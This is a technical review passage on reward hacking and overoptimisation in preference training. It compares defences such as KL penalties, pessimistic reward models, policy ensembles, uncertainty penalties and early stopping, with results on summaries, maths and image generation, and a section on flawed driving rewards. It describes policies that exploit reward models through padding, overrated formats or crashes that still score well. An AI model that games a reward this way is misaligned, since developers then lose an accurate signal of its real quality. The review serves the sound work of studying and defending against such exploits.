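Xu's group tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Every policy and reward model was a version of Pythia-1B. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each policy's summaries with the human ones. The starting model won 25.6% of these comparisons. The table shows the results after PPO, with divergence measured from the reference policy.

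| Reward in PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Reward model trained with PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward. The second policy moved far from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries, at least with Qwen as the judge, so a large divergence isn't in itself a sign of reward hacking. Using both defences together worked worse than using either alone, which fits the researchers' view that the KL penalty adds unnecessary pessimism.

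The gain over ordinary practice was small, though. PPO with PET and no penalty beat PPO trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty by 0.6 points. Averaged over two random seeds, the scores were 41.4% and 40.5%. When Qwen judged the two policies' summaries head to head, PET had a clearer lead, winning 57.2% of comparisons, but it won only 51.2% against direct preference optimisation (DPO). The team lists a single KL coefficient, β = 0.05, for its PPO runs, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed the gap.

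On a second task, continuing a film review in a positive tone, PET's advantage depended on the seed. PET's first run scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for KL-penalised PPO. Its two-seed average was 96.1%, which implies about 93.9% for the second run, below DPO. The score was the probability of positive sentiment according to the same model that had labelled the training data, so the judge and the true reward were the same.

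PET also improved best-of-N on the summaries. (The paper's table of these results names the film-review dataset in its caption, but the figures match those that the text gives for summaries.)

| Reward used to choose | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Reward model trained with PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

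Best-of-N results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at N = 128, so overoptimisation had not yet begun. PET's lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6 as N rose to 128. Part of its benefit here may come simply from an extra round of training on samples from this base policy, which would make its reward model better at ranking them.

The PPO result is surprising because it goes beyond what the theorem covers. PET trained the reward model against best-of-64 sampling, which can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its divergence from that policy is at most log 64, or about 4.2. PPO reached a divergence of 114, where neither this training nor the theorem offers any protection, yet the policy did not collapse. The lower scores may have generalised well beyond the responses used in PET. The experiment doesn't show whether this would hold for a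 larger policy, a longer run or a broader task, and human evaluators did not check the summaries.

The comparison omits an obvious rival, InferenceTimePessimism, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that builds pessimism into the choice among sampled responses. Huang's experiments used 8,192 samples, but Xu's group could use only 64, and the method had a low win rate with so few. The group considered this an unfair test and left the result out.

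### Covering one policy or all of them

Instead of dropping the KL penalty, other researchers have looked for a measure of distance that tracks missing evidence better. Their starting point is the coverage assumption. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure how well a dataset covers a policy π with a coefficient that, for a single prompt, is

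C(π) = sum over responses y of π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x)

where π_data is the distribution that the responses in the dataset came from. If π always writes the same response, C is 1 divided by that response's share of the data. It is 100 for a response that makes up 1% of the data and 10,000 for one that makes up 0.01%.

Barla and colleagues' standard for avoiding overoptimisation is a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover a single policy. Under such a guarantee, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The known guarantees for methods without pessimism, such as DPO, depend on the worst-covered policy. A nonsensical response that makes up one millionth of the data then raises C to a million, even though no good policy would write it. The limits for choosing by a lower bound and by the raw score differ in the same way.

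The coefficient C(π) is one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from π_data, so if the data came from the reference policy, penalizing the chi-squared divergence from that policy penalizes poor coverage. A KL penalty grows much more slowly as coverage worsens. Suppose the policy puts half its probability on a response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times. The KL divergence is then about 3.9 and the chi-squared divergence about 2,500. If the reference policy writes it once in 100 million times, the KL divergence roughly doubles, to 8.5, while the chi-squared divergence rises to 25 million.

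The larger increase more closely matches how evidence about a response's reward shrinks as the response becomes rarer. A response with probability p appears about np times among n samples, so the typical error of its estimated reward is proportional to 1/√(np). That error grows 100-fold between the two cases, as does the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

The same property helps with heavy tails. If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of s under the reference policy, no policy can raise the average error by more than s times the square root of its chi-squared divergence. In the earlier example with the 1/t³ tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as t rises from 100 to a million, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million, so the exploit incurs a larger penalty as it becomes more extreme. This limit does not apply if the errors have an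 infinite standard deviation.

Huang and colleagues built a DPO-like method on the chi-squared divergence in 2024. According to Barla and colleagues, its guarantee depends on the coverage of a single policy and holds for neural networks as well as for simple tables of responses. But the guarantee assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy. Its limit grows with the square root of C if C is known in advance, and in proportion to C otherwise. In Xu's experiments, the method won 39.2% of comparisons with human summaries, slightly fewer than KL-penalised PPO did.

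### Agreement among policies

Developers often train on responses that other models wrote. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose exact probabilities outsiders can't obtain. Barla's team therefore looked for a guarantee that doesn't require knowing where the data came from. Their method, PEPO, uses an ensemble of policies instead of reward models. It splits the comparisons into L separate subsets, trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious form of DPO, and combines the policies by taking the lowest probability any of them gives to a response.

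The example below uses three policies and invented probabilities. It leaves out a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 60% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| Good answer | 30% | 35% | 40% | 30% | 67% |
| Plain answer | 10% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 22% |

Only the first policy favours the exploit, perhaps because its subset contains a few misleading comparisons, and the other two override it. A plain average would have given the exploit 25%.

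Rescaling over every possible response is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and decides whether to accept it. The chance of acceptance is the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. If the response is rejected, PEPO draws again. In the example, the lowest probabilities add up to 45%, so this takes about 2.2 draws on average. It takes more draws when the policies disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" once it reaches a limit. Their larger experiments used a faster approximation that compares the policies one token at a time.

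PEPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match, and it holds wherever the data came from. However, the proof covers only finitely many prompts and responses with no generalisation between them, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. The theorem also requires an impractically large ensemble, such as 59 policies for one prompt with 1,000 possible responses at 95% confidence. In the experiments, two or three policies were enough to stop the win rate from falling during training, and on two of the models adding more made the results worse because each policy then learned from less data.

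PEPO was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons when that model was a Llama model and 87.2% when it was Mistral-7B. The chi-squared method reached 70.7% and 82.8%. These figures come from each method's best epoch, so they don't depend on one method having collapsed by the end. The chi-squared method was at a disadvantage because its guarantee requires data from the reference policy, and the training data came from elsewhere. PEPO still has a KL penalty in its objective, and it needs the whole ensemble to generate text. It suits the last stage of training because it doesn't leave a single model to train further.

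In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) present two algorithms, P3O and PRPO, that do not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that every response has its own score. The algorithms can instead learn from a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. This matters when preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can represent them. The researchers claim that pessimism about preferences outside the range of the data makes the algorithms provably robust to overoptimisation, and they report that the algorithms resisted it on summaries and assistant replies.

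### How many reward models to guard against

Another way to be pessimistic is to write down a set of plausible reward models and train a policy that does well under the worst of them. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, choose the policy that maximises

minimum over r in the set of { V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

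As in the method by Yan's group, the worst case is taken over whole reward models, not separately for each response. The set of models is difficult to choose. It may not contain a good approximation to the true reward if it is too small, and the policy can't move away from the reference policy if it is too rich. Suppose one model in the set gives a point for answering in lists and another takes a point away. Using more lists than the reference policy does loses under the second model and using fewer loses under the first, so the safest choice is the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation.

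Their training method, distillation, needs no reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of responses and adjusts the policy until the difference in β · log( π / π_ref ) between the two responses equals the difference in their rewards, as it does in the exact solution for KL-penalised training. For a single reward model, Fisch and colleagues prove that this gives the same policy as KL-penalised reinforcement learning if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the pairs. No finite dataset meets that condition. The pessimistic version lets the policy match whichever reward model in the set it already fits best, and adds a second KL term that measures divergence in the opposite direction, so it relies on KL penalties more than ordinary training does.

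Fisch's team tested it on deliberately biased data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries, treated its scores as the truth, and relabelled all the pairs with it. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were the most misleading.

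The team built the pessimistic ensemble from five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary was preferred no more than half the time, this ensemble clearly beat DPO and usually beat distillation from a single reward model. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best. On a dataset of assistant conversations with no added bias, the ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

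The ensemble could counter this bias because its five models disagreed about length. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy most often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. An ensemble built instead from copies of one reward model, saved at different points in its training, gave no benefit. The useful disagreement came from the subsets, which the researchers could construct only because they knew length was the problem.

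## How strong should the defence be, and how can anyone tell?

Every defence described so far has at least one parameter that somebody has to set. If it is too low, the exploit survives, and if it is too high, the policy learns little. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried six strengths of one pessimistic penalty on school mathematics, then used the penalty on two harder sets of problems. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with a penalty that partly adjusts itself. The table compares their parameters with those of the earlier methods.

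| Method | Free parameter | What the right value depends on | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β | Scale of the scores; accuracy of the reward model far from the reference policy | Coste and colleagues: for each method, the value with the best final gold score |
| Cap or sigmoid | Height of the ceiling, or slope and centre | Score of the best honest answer to the prompt | Fu's team: a standard sigmoid centred on reference responses |
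| Variance penalty | λ | Scale of the scores; how well disagreement matches real error | Coste and colleagues: 0.5 for best-of-N, which performed best |
| Ensemble | Number of models | Memory; how much the models' errors differ | Coste and colleagues: five, after comparing final gold scores |
| PET | λ | Range of the rewards; variety of reward functions the network can represent; number of comparisons | Xu and colleagues: 0.1, from an earlier paper |
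| Caution | Weight of the penalty; design of the predictor | Reliability of the reward model on these prompts | Yu and colleagues: accuracy on problems with known answers |
| GARDO | β; share of images to penalise; rules for resets | How often the proxy overrates an image | He and colleagues: fixed starting values, then automatic adjustment |

PET, the pessimistic fine-tuning from the previous section, is the only method in the table with a theorem that prescribes its parameter. In the notation used here, the prescription is

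λ = 2√6 · √(log K) / ( (1 + e^R)² · √n )

where rewards lie between −R and R, n is the number of comparisons, and K grows with the number of distinct reward functions the network can represent. With R = 3 and n = 100,000, λ is about 0.0001 if log K is 10. It is about 1 if log K is a billion, which is conceivable for a network with a billion parameters. Lowering R from 3 to 1 multiplies λ by 32. A developer knows neither R nor K with any precision, so the theorem leaves a range of several orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues used 0.1 and cited the settings in Rafailov's paper on direct preference optimization, where the coefficient β weights a KL penalty and has a different job.

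### Penalising what a small network can't predict

The caution study takes a technique for exploration and reverses its sign. In exploration, a designer may train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and reward the agent for reaching states where the prediction is poor, because a poor prediction suggests that the state is new. Yu and colleagues lower a response's score when the prediction is poor. Their method has three steps:

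1. Record the features T(x, y) that the reward model computes partway through its layers when it reads a response.
2. Train a small predictor P(x, y) to reproduce these features on ordinary responses from the policy.
3. When choosing among N responses, take the one with the highest r − λ · u, where u is the squared distance between P and T.

The predictor learns to reproduce the features of its training responses, and its error should be larger on other kinds of responses. Training it requires prompts but no human comparisons, and calculating u takes about as much compute as scoring the response again.

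The researchers use the policy's own responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, so u measures how unusual a response is for the policy rather than how little evidence there is about its quality. The KL penalty has a similar limitation.

In the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, generated up to 512 responses to each problem in GSM8K, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project picked one. A pick counted as good only if its answer was correct. The predictor had trained on up to 5,000 examples from separate GSM8K problems. The researchers rescaled both the reward and the penalty to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

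The reported strength is a mixing weight w, where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone. If the two weights sum to 1, the combined score is (1 − w) · r − w · u. This ranks responses in the same order as r − λ · u with λ = w / (1 − w). The last column comes from a control in which the predictor learned the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's.

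| w | Equivalent λ | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Control at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | no limit | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell almost 8 points from its peak as N rose to 512. A strong penalty prevented most of that drop. The control prevented much less of it, so the method depends on predicting features relevant to the reward model.

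The last row is surprising because at w = 1 the reward model's score plays no part in the choice, yet picking the most typical of 512 responses was nearly as accurate as using the best mixture. Formatting explains some of this. The prompt told the model to put its final number after a special marker, and the researchers note that the penalty alone filters out responses that don't. A short program could do the same, so part of the gain may not carry over to tasks without a fixed format.

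In one example, a problem says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. A long step-by-step response used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and got 50. The reward model ranked this response first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first.

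### The best strength changes with the problems

Yu and colleagues then applied the same predictor, still trained only on GSM8K, to MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and to BigBench-Hard, which has reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
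| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The paper's appendix gives the penalty's weight in the middle row as 0.2 in its text but 0.8 in its list of settings. The correct value is probably 0.8, because the row's GSM8K result of 81.1% is close to the 81.0% that the sweep found at 0.8 and far from the 72.5% at 0.2. If so, the combined runs gave the penalty four times the weight of the reward model, and the reward model's fifth of the weight was still enough to halve accuracy on BigBench-Hard.

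The researchers say the method doesn't need delicate tuning. That is fair on GSM8K, where every weight from 0.6 upwards came within 1.2 points of the best result at N = 512. But they also say the best weight varies with the task and has to be larger where the reward model is less reliable. A developer who tuned the weight on GSM8K and then moved to BigBench-Hard would have got 11.0% instead of 22.1%. Ignoring the reward model and always choosing the most typical response would have lost only 0.8 points on GSM8K, but that isn't a general solution, because the most typical response is rarely the best essay or piece of advice.

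The rescaling adds another difficulty. Suppose the reward model's scores vary twice as much on a new set of prompts as on the responses the developer used to rescale them, while the penalty varies as before. A weight of 0.8 then acts like a λ of 2 instead of 4, even though nobody has changed the weight.

The paper's headline improvement of 15.5% is a relative figure that compares the penalty's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both use 512 samples, the gain is still large, at 9.6 percentage points.

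The study's theory explains why λ is hard to set. In a simplified linear model, true quality depends only on familiar features. The reward model judges those correctly but also gives some weight, of size b, to unfamiliar features that have nothing to do with quality. The proof requires

λ ≥ b / (1 − c)

where c is the fraction by which the uncertainty estimate may fall short. The guaranteed limit on the loss of quality doesn't grow with N, but it does grow in proportion to λ. Suppose b is 2 and the uncertainty estimate is exact. With λ = 1, an exploit still gains 1 point for each unit of unfamiliarity. With λ = 2 it gains nothing, and λ = 8 also removes the gain but makes the limit on the loss four times as high. The ideal λ thus equals the size of the reward model's error where data are missing, which is exactly what the designer doesn't know.

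Designers also can't rely on training error to choose the predictor. Four small designs had training errors between 0.242 and 0.281 and reached between 81.3% and 82.2% at N = 512. Two larger designs, closer to the reward model's own architecture, had an error of only 0.127 but reached 80.2% and 78.4%. The researchers attribute this to a very good predictor also reproducing the features of unusual responses. A perfect predictor would give every response a penalty of zero. The number of layers matters too. In a test on 100 problems, accuracy after the full 100 samples rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, though that is a difference of only seven problems.

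### Can a formula set λ?

Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ, the weight on an ensemble's variance penalty, to 1/(2β), leaving the designer only β to choose. Their case for the rule is theoretical. The rule also has one practical advantage over a constant λ, whose right value depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer doubles every score and β, the variance quadruples and λ halves, so the penalty doubles along with the scores.

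The rule assumes that the adversary has the same β as the policy, a choice made for simplicity. Hahami and colleagues say the adversary could instead use c · β, where c reflects the desired pessimism. λ would then be 1/(2cβ), and c would be a new parameter to choose.

The rule also works only if the ensemble's variance matches its real error. Neither of the two ensembles of five from the discussion of shared errors meets this condition. In the ensemble with a large shared error, the estimated variance averages 0.25 but the error of the mean score has a variance of 1.05, so λ should be about four times the formula's value. In the ensemble without a shared error, the estimated variance averages 1.25 but the error of the mean score has a variance of 0.25, so λ should be a fifth of the formula's value. At the same β, the right λ for the first ensemble is 21 times the right λ for the second.

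Ordinary training makes calibration worse. The Bradley–Terry loss gives a pair the same label whether the annotator was 51% or 99% sure. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the annotator's confidence and training to minimise the squared difference between it and the predicted probability. A language model acting as annotator can supply confidence figures, but these may also be wrong.

Even a well-calibrated ensemble of five models has the 71% error in its variance estimate. That error is √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of models, so reducing it to 20% takes 51 models, and 10% takes 201.

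Optimisation makes this imprecision more harmful. If the scores follow bell curves, independently for each response, five models will show less than a tenth of the true variance on about 1.8% of responses. Among 100 highly uncertain responses, there is an 83% chance that at least one looks this safe by luck. Best-of-N would favour that response because its penalty is too small, which is a form of the winner's curse.

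The rule cannot set λ in two common situations. Best-of-N has no KL coefficient, so it has no β, and when developers run PPO without a KL penalty, β is zero and the formula makes λ infinite. The rule therefore gives no λ for the caution experiment. Where it does apply, developers no longer have to choose λ separately, but they still have to find a good β.

### The measure of success is another proxy

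To choose between settings, a developer has to compare the true quality of the resulting policies, using a measure that played no part in training. Neither the proxy reward nor the penalised reward is suitable, because a weaker defence usually gives a higher proxy reward, and the penalised reward falls as λ rises even if the responses stay the same.

Human judgement is the obvious way to choose a setting, but separating similar settings takes many judgements. Suppose people compare each policy's responses with a baseline, and the win rates are near 50%. If the judgements are independent, it takes about 5,000 per setting for a 2-point difference in true win rates to equal two standard errors. A sweep over six settings would take 30,000, approaching the 46,000 pairs on which Coste's team trained its reward models. A difference of 0.6 points, PET's lead over the KL penalty on summaries, would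 take about 56,000 judgements per policy. Showing people two policies' responses side by side requires fewer judgements, but detecting small differences still takes many.

Most researchers use a judge model instead, which is another proxy. Suppose a weak defence produces padded responses with a true win rate of 52%, and a stronger one produces concise responses with a true win rate of 56%. If the judge's bias towards length adds 8 points to the weak defence's win rate, the measured rates are 60% and 56%, and the developer picks the weaker defence. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

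A judge model does have one advantage over the reward model. Training searches an enormous number of possible responses for those that the reward model overrates, while a developer who tests six settings uses the judge to choose among only six. The judge's own random errors therefore have little chance to mislead the developer, but a bias that the judge shares with the reward model still affects the choice.

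The studies in the table differ in how far their measure of success can be trusted:

- In the ensemble experiments, the gold model's scores were correct by construction. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues picked β = 0.1 for the mean rule and 0.01 for the other methods because those values gave the best final gold scores. They also report that most reasonable values of λ worked, so it may need no tuning. A developer with real annotators has no gold score to confirm either finding.
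- Xu and colleagues relied on a judge model to compare summaries.
- In the caution study, the answers were known, so nothing had to stand in for correctness.

There is little reason to expect a weight λ tuned on mathematics, where answers are known, to suit open-ended requests such as medical advice. In the caution study, the best weight changed even between three sets of reasoning problems that all had checkable answers.

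### Finding where quality turns

Some methods look for the setting itself instead of asking the designer for it. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) look for the threshold at which hacking begins. For best-of-N, the computing side of such a search is simple, because a developer can store one large set of responses and reuse it for every N. Sort M stored responses from the lowest to the highest reward, and let qᵢ be the true quality of the i-th. The average quality of best-of-N is then

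sum over i of qᵢ · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that the i-th response has the highest reward in a random group of N. For example, suppose four responses have true qualities of 0, 1, 3 and 1, in order of reward. The average quality is 1.25 for N = 1, 1.67 for N = 2, 1.5 for N = 3 and 1 for N = 4, so the turning point is at N = 2. To test a different λ, the developer sorts the same responses by their penalised reward and repeats the sum.

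Coste and colleagues used this formula with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Writing and scoring these 12.5 million responses took about 700 hours on A100 processors. A large developer can afford this computing, but the formula also needs the true quality of each response, and people can't judge 12.5 million of them. People could instead judge just the highest-scoring responses, which carry nearly all the weight when N is large. The resulting threshold would still apply only to prompts like the ones used to find it.

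Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) replace fixed weights with constraints whose multipliers adjust automatically. Applied to the KL penalty, the idea is to choose a target divergence d instead of β, and to update β after each step:

β ← max( 0, β + η · (KL − d) )

The constant η sets the speed of adjustment. If the target is 10, the current divergence is 14 and η is 0.01, β rises by 0.04. β keeps rising until the policy moves back towards the reference policy, and falls once the divergence drops below 10.

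The designer no longer needs to know how β relates to the scale of the scores. The target d also has a clearer meaning than β, and it may carry over better between models of different sizes, since true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both policy sizes that Gao's team tested. But it does not carry over between reward models. PET's policy still wrote good summaries at a divergence of 114, while the policy trained on the ordinary reward model did best with a penalty that held it near 9. The right target is the divergence at which true quality peaks, so the designer still needs a measure of quality to choose d, as they would to choose β. Limiting the reward instead has the same drawback, because the designer must know the reward at which quality begins to fall.

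### Penalising only the doubtful samples

To avoid holding back good images along with bad ones, He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. The main reward comes from an automatic test, such as whether the picture contains the right objects. Two other reward models, one for visual appeal and one trained on human preferences, score the same images but do not directly reward the policy. The uncertainty of an image is

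u = (share of the batch it beats on the main reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the main reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.70. An image that does well on all three has an uncertainty near zero. Unlike ensemble variance, this measure flags only images that score unusually high on the main reward.

At first, the KL penalty applies to the most uncertain 10% of images. The method replaces the reference policy with the current one at least every 100 steps, much like the resets that Ackermann's team tested on text. It also gives more weight to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

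The table shows results after 2,000 training steps with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. GenEval, the main reward, tests whether images match prompts about counts, colours and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore are models of human preference not used in this training. The runs in the two middle rows omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that omission alone slightly reduced the damage.

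| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| β = 0.01 on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 on the doubtful images | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the main reward of the unpenalised run and avoided most of that run's quality loss. But its HPSv3 and PickScore results ended slightly below their starting values, whereas the uniform penalty raised both. Some of GARDO's advantage comes from its diversity adjustment, because HPSv3 was only 8.61 without that adjustment. Whether GARDO or the uniform penalty did better depends on how much picture quality is worth giving up for a more accurate composition, and neither score measures that.

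He and colleagues list five measures as unseen during training, but two of them are the reward models that decide which images to penalise. The method uses those two to steer the policy, so gains on them are weaker evidence, and only the other three measures provide a separate check.

A counting task gives clearer evidence of the harm an overly strong penalty does. The team trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, it drew the right number 41% of the time with a uniform β of 0.04, 56% with 0.01, and 77% with either GARDO or no penalty. When the prompt asked for ten objects, a number absent from training, it succeeded 38% of the time with GARDO, 28% without a penalty and 9% with a uniform β of 0.04. With a different training algorithm and the same β of 0.04, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 after 400 steps, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for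 the uniform penalty.

The method has more settings than the penalty it replaces. Besides β, the designer chooses the starting share of images, the factors by which that share grows and shrinks, the period over which the method compares uncertainty, the two conditions for a reset, and the extra reward models.

The automatic adjustment may also do little. It raises the share of penalised images by 10% when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds its recent maximum, and lowers it by 10% when the average falls below its recent minimum. But if no images tie, the average fraction of images that an image beats is the same for every reward model, just under one half. The two averages in the formula as it stands then cancel, so the batch's average uncertainty is zero however much hacking there is. Ties on the main reward lower the average uncertainty, so the penalised share could even shrink as more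 images reach the maximum score. In the reported runs, the penalised share stayed near the 10% that the team had picked by hand.

If 40% of the images exploited the reward, penalising 10% of all images would miss at least three quarters of those exploiting it. Raising the penalised share to 40% would take 15 successive increases. An exploit that the two extra reward models also overrate would not stand out.

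### Stopping in time

Early stopping needs no penalty. The developer saves copies of the policy during training and keeps the best one, or uses a smaller N when sampling. In the caution results, the reward model alone at the best N scored 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BigBench-Hard, higher than the 10.1% and 11.0% it scored with the penalty at N = 512. On GSM8K, it scored 79.3% alone at the best N, compared with 81.1% for the combination. The researchers could find the best N only because they knew the answers.

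Without known answers, the developer needs some other sign that quality has peaked. Fu's team suggests stopping when the reward levels off, which is possible with a sigmoid but not with an unbounded score that keeps rising. Disagreement within an ensemble is another possible sign. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean of five reward models, the variance between the models grew almost threefold with clean labels, but it started much lower than with noisy ones. The variance would therefore cross a fixed threshold at different stages in the two cases, and with noisy enough labels it could be above the threshold before training began.

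A developer can also have a judge score the saved copies. This takes only one training run, while a search over β or λ takes one for each value. But choosing the copy with the highest score brings back the winner's curse. Suppose 20 copies are equally good, and the judge compares each with a baseline on 200 prompts. Each win rate then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring copy will appear, on average, about 6.6 points better than it is. Scoring that copy again on fresh prompts corrects the estimate, but any bias in the judge remains.

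## How much must the designer already know about the task?

A sweep or a formula can help set a defence's strength, but the designer must still decide what to aim it at. Suppose a designer is training a self-driving car in simulation. For a penalty, they must name an exploit, such as weaving between lanes to gain speed. Penalising every lane change would discourage weaving, but it would also discourage the car from moving away from an erratic driver. For a potential, they must define progress. The distance left to the destination is one option, but it is misleading when the only way round a closed road leads away from the destination. For an uncertainty penalty, they must choose what counts as typical. If they use recordings of motorway driving, the car may be penalised for entering an ordinary roundabout. Recordings of hurried commuters could make tailgating count as typical.

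For language models, the pessimistic methods treat the comparison data, the starting model's responses or the policy's own responses as typical. With any of these choices, the designer assumes that typical responses are also acceptable.

### A reward that prefers a crash to a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, and examined ten of the rewards closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of these gave the crashing car a higher total. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

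Another came from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its reward for each step is

r = Δd + 0.05 · Δv − 0.00002 · Δc − 2 · Δs − 2 · Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the gain in speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is new collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the other lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long, and a car reaches 60 km/h, covers 500 metres, swerves fully into the other lane and is wrecked. It earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, less 0.00002 for the damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A parked car earns 0 and a completed trip earns 1,003.

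A larger penalty would fix the ranking, but choosing its size takes a judgement about risk. Let P be an extra charge for a crash, and let q be the share of trips that end in one. Driving then earns more than staying parked if

(1 − q) · 1,003 + q · (501 − P) > 0

P has to be about 100,000 for the car to stay parked whenever it would crash more than once in 100 trips, and about a million if the threshold is once in 1,000 trips. The designer can't get P from the simulator, because the right value depends on how much danger people accept for the sake of a journey. Even under the stricter of the two rewards that favoured parking, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed about once per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash.

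The points for progress in the CARLA reward resemble a potential, except that the car keeps them when a crash ends the episode. Setting the final potential to zero, as the theorem on potential-based shaping requires, would remove 500 points after the crash and 1,000 after a completed trip. The designer would then have to specify separately the reward for arriving and the penalty for crashing.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained policy crashes often, so a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to that value as the policy improves.

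### Tuning until the policy looks right

Eight of the teams whose papers Knox and colleagues reviewed explained how they chose their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, watched how the policy behaved, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This removes exploits that show up in the tests, which may be why the reviewers found no blatant ones in the published policies. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used during tuning, and the final training run is often longer. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane. The reviewers examined eight of these 13 papers closely and found none that separated the hints from the true objective.

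People find this kind of tuning hard even in very small problems. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues), in which practitioners struggled to write a sound reward for a simple simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. In the 2025 paper's own study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the same world. They picked a reward that worked 41% more often when they had a score for how well each reward agreed with a person's preferences.

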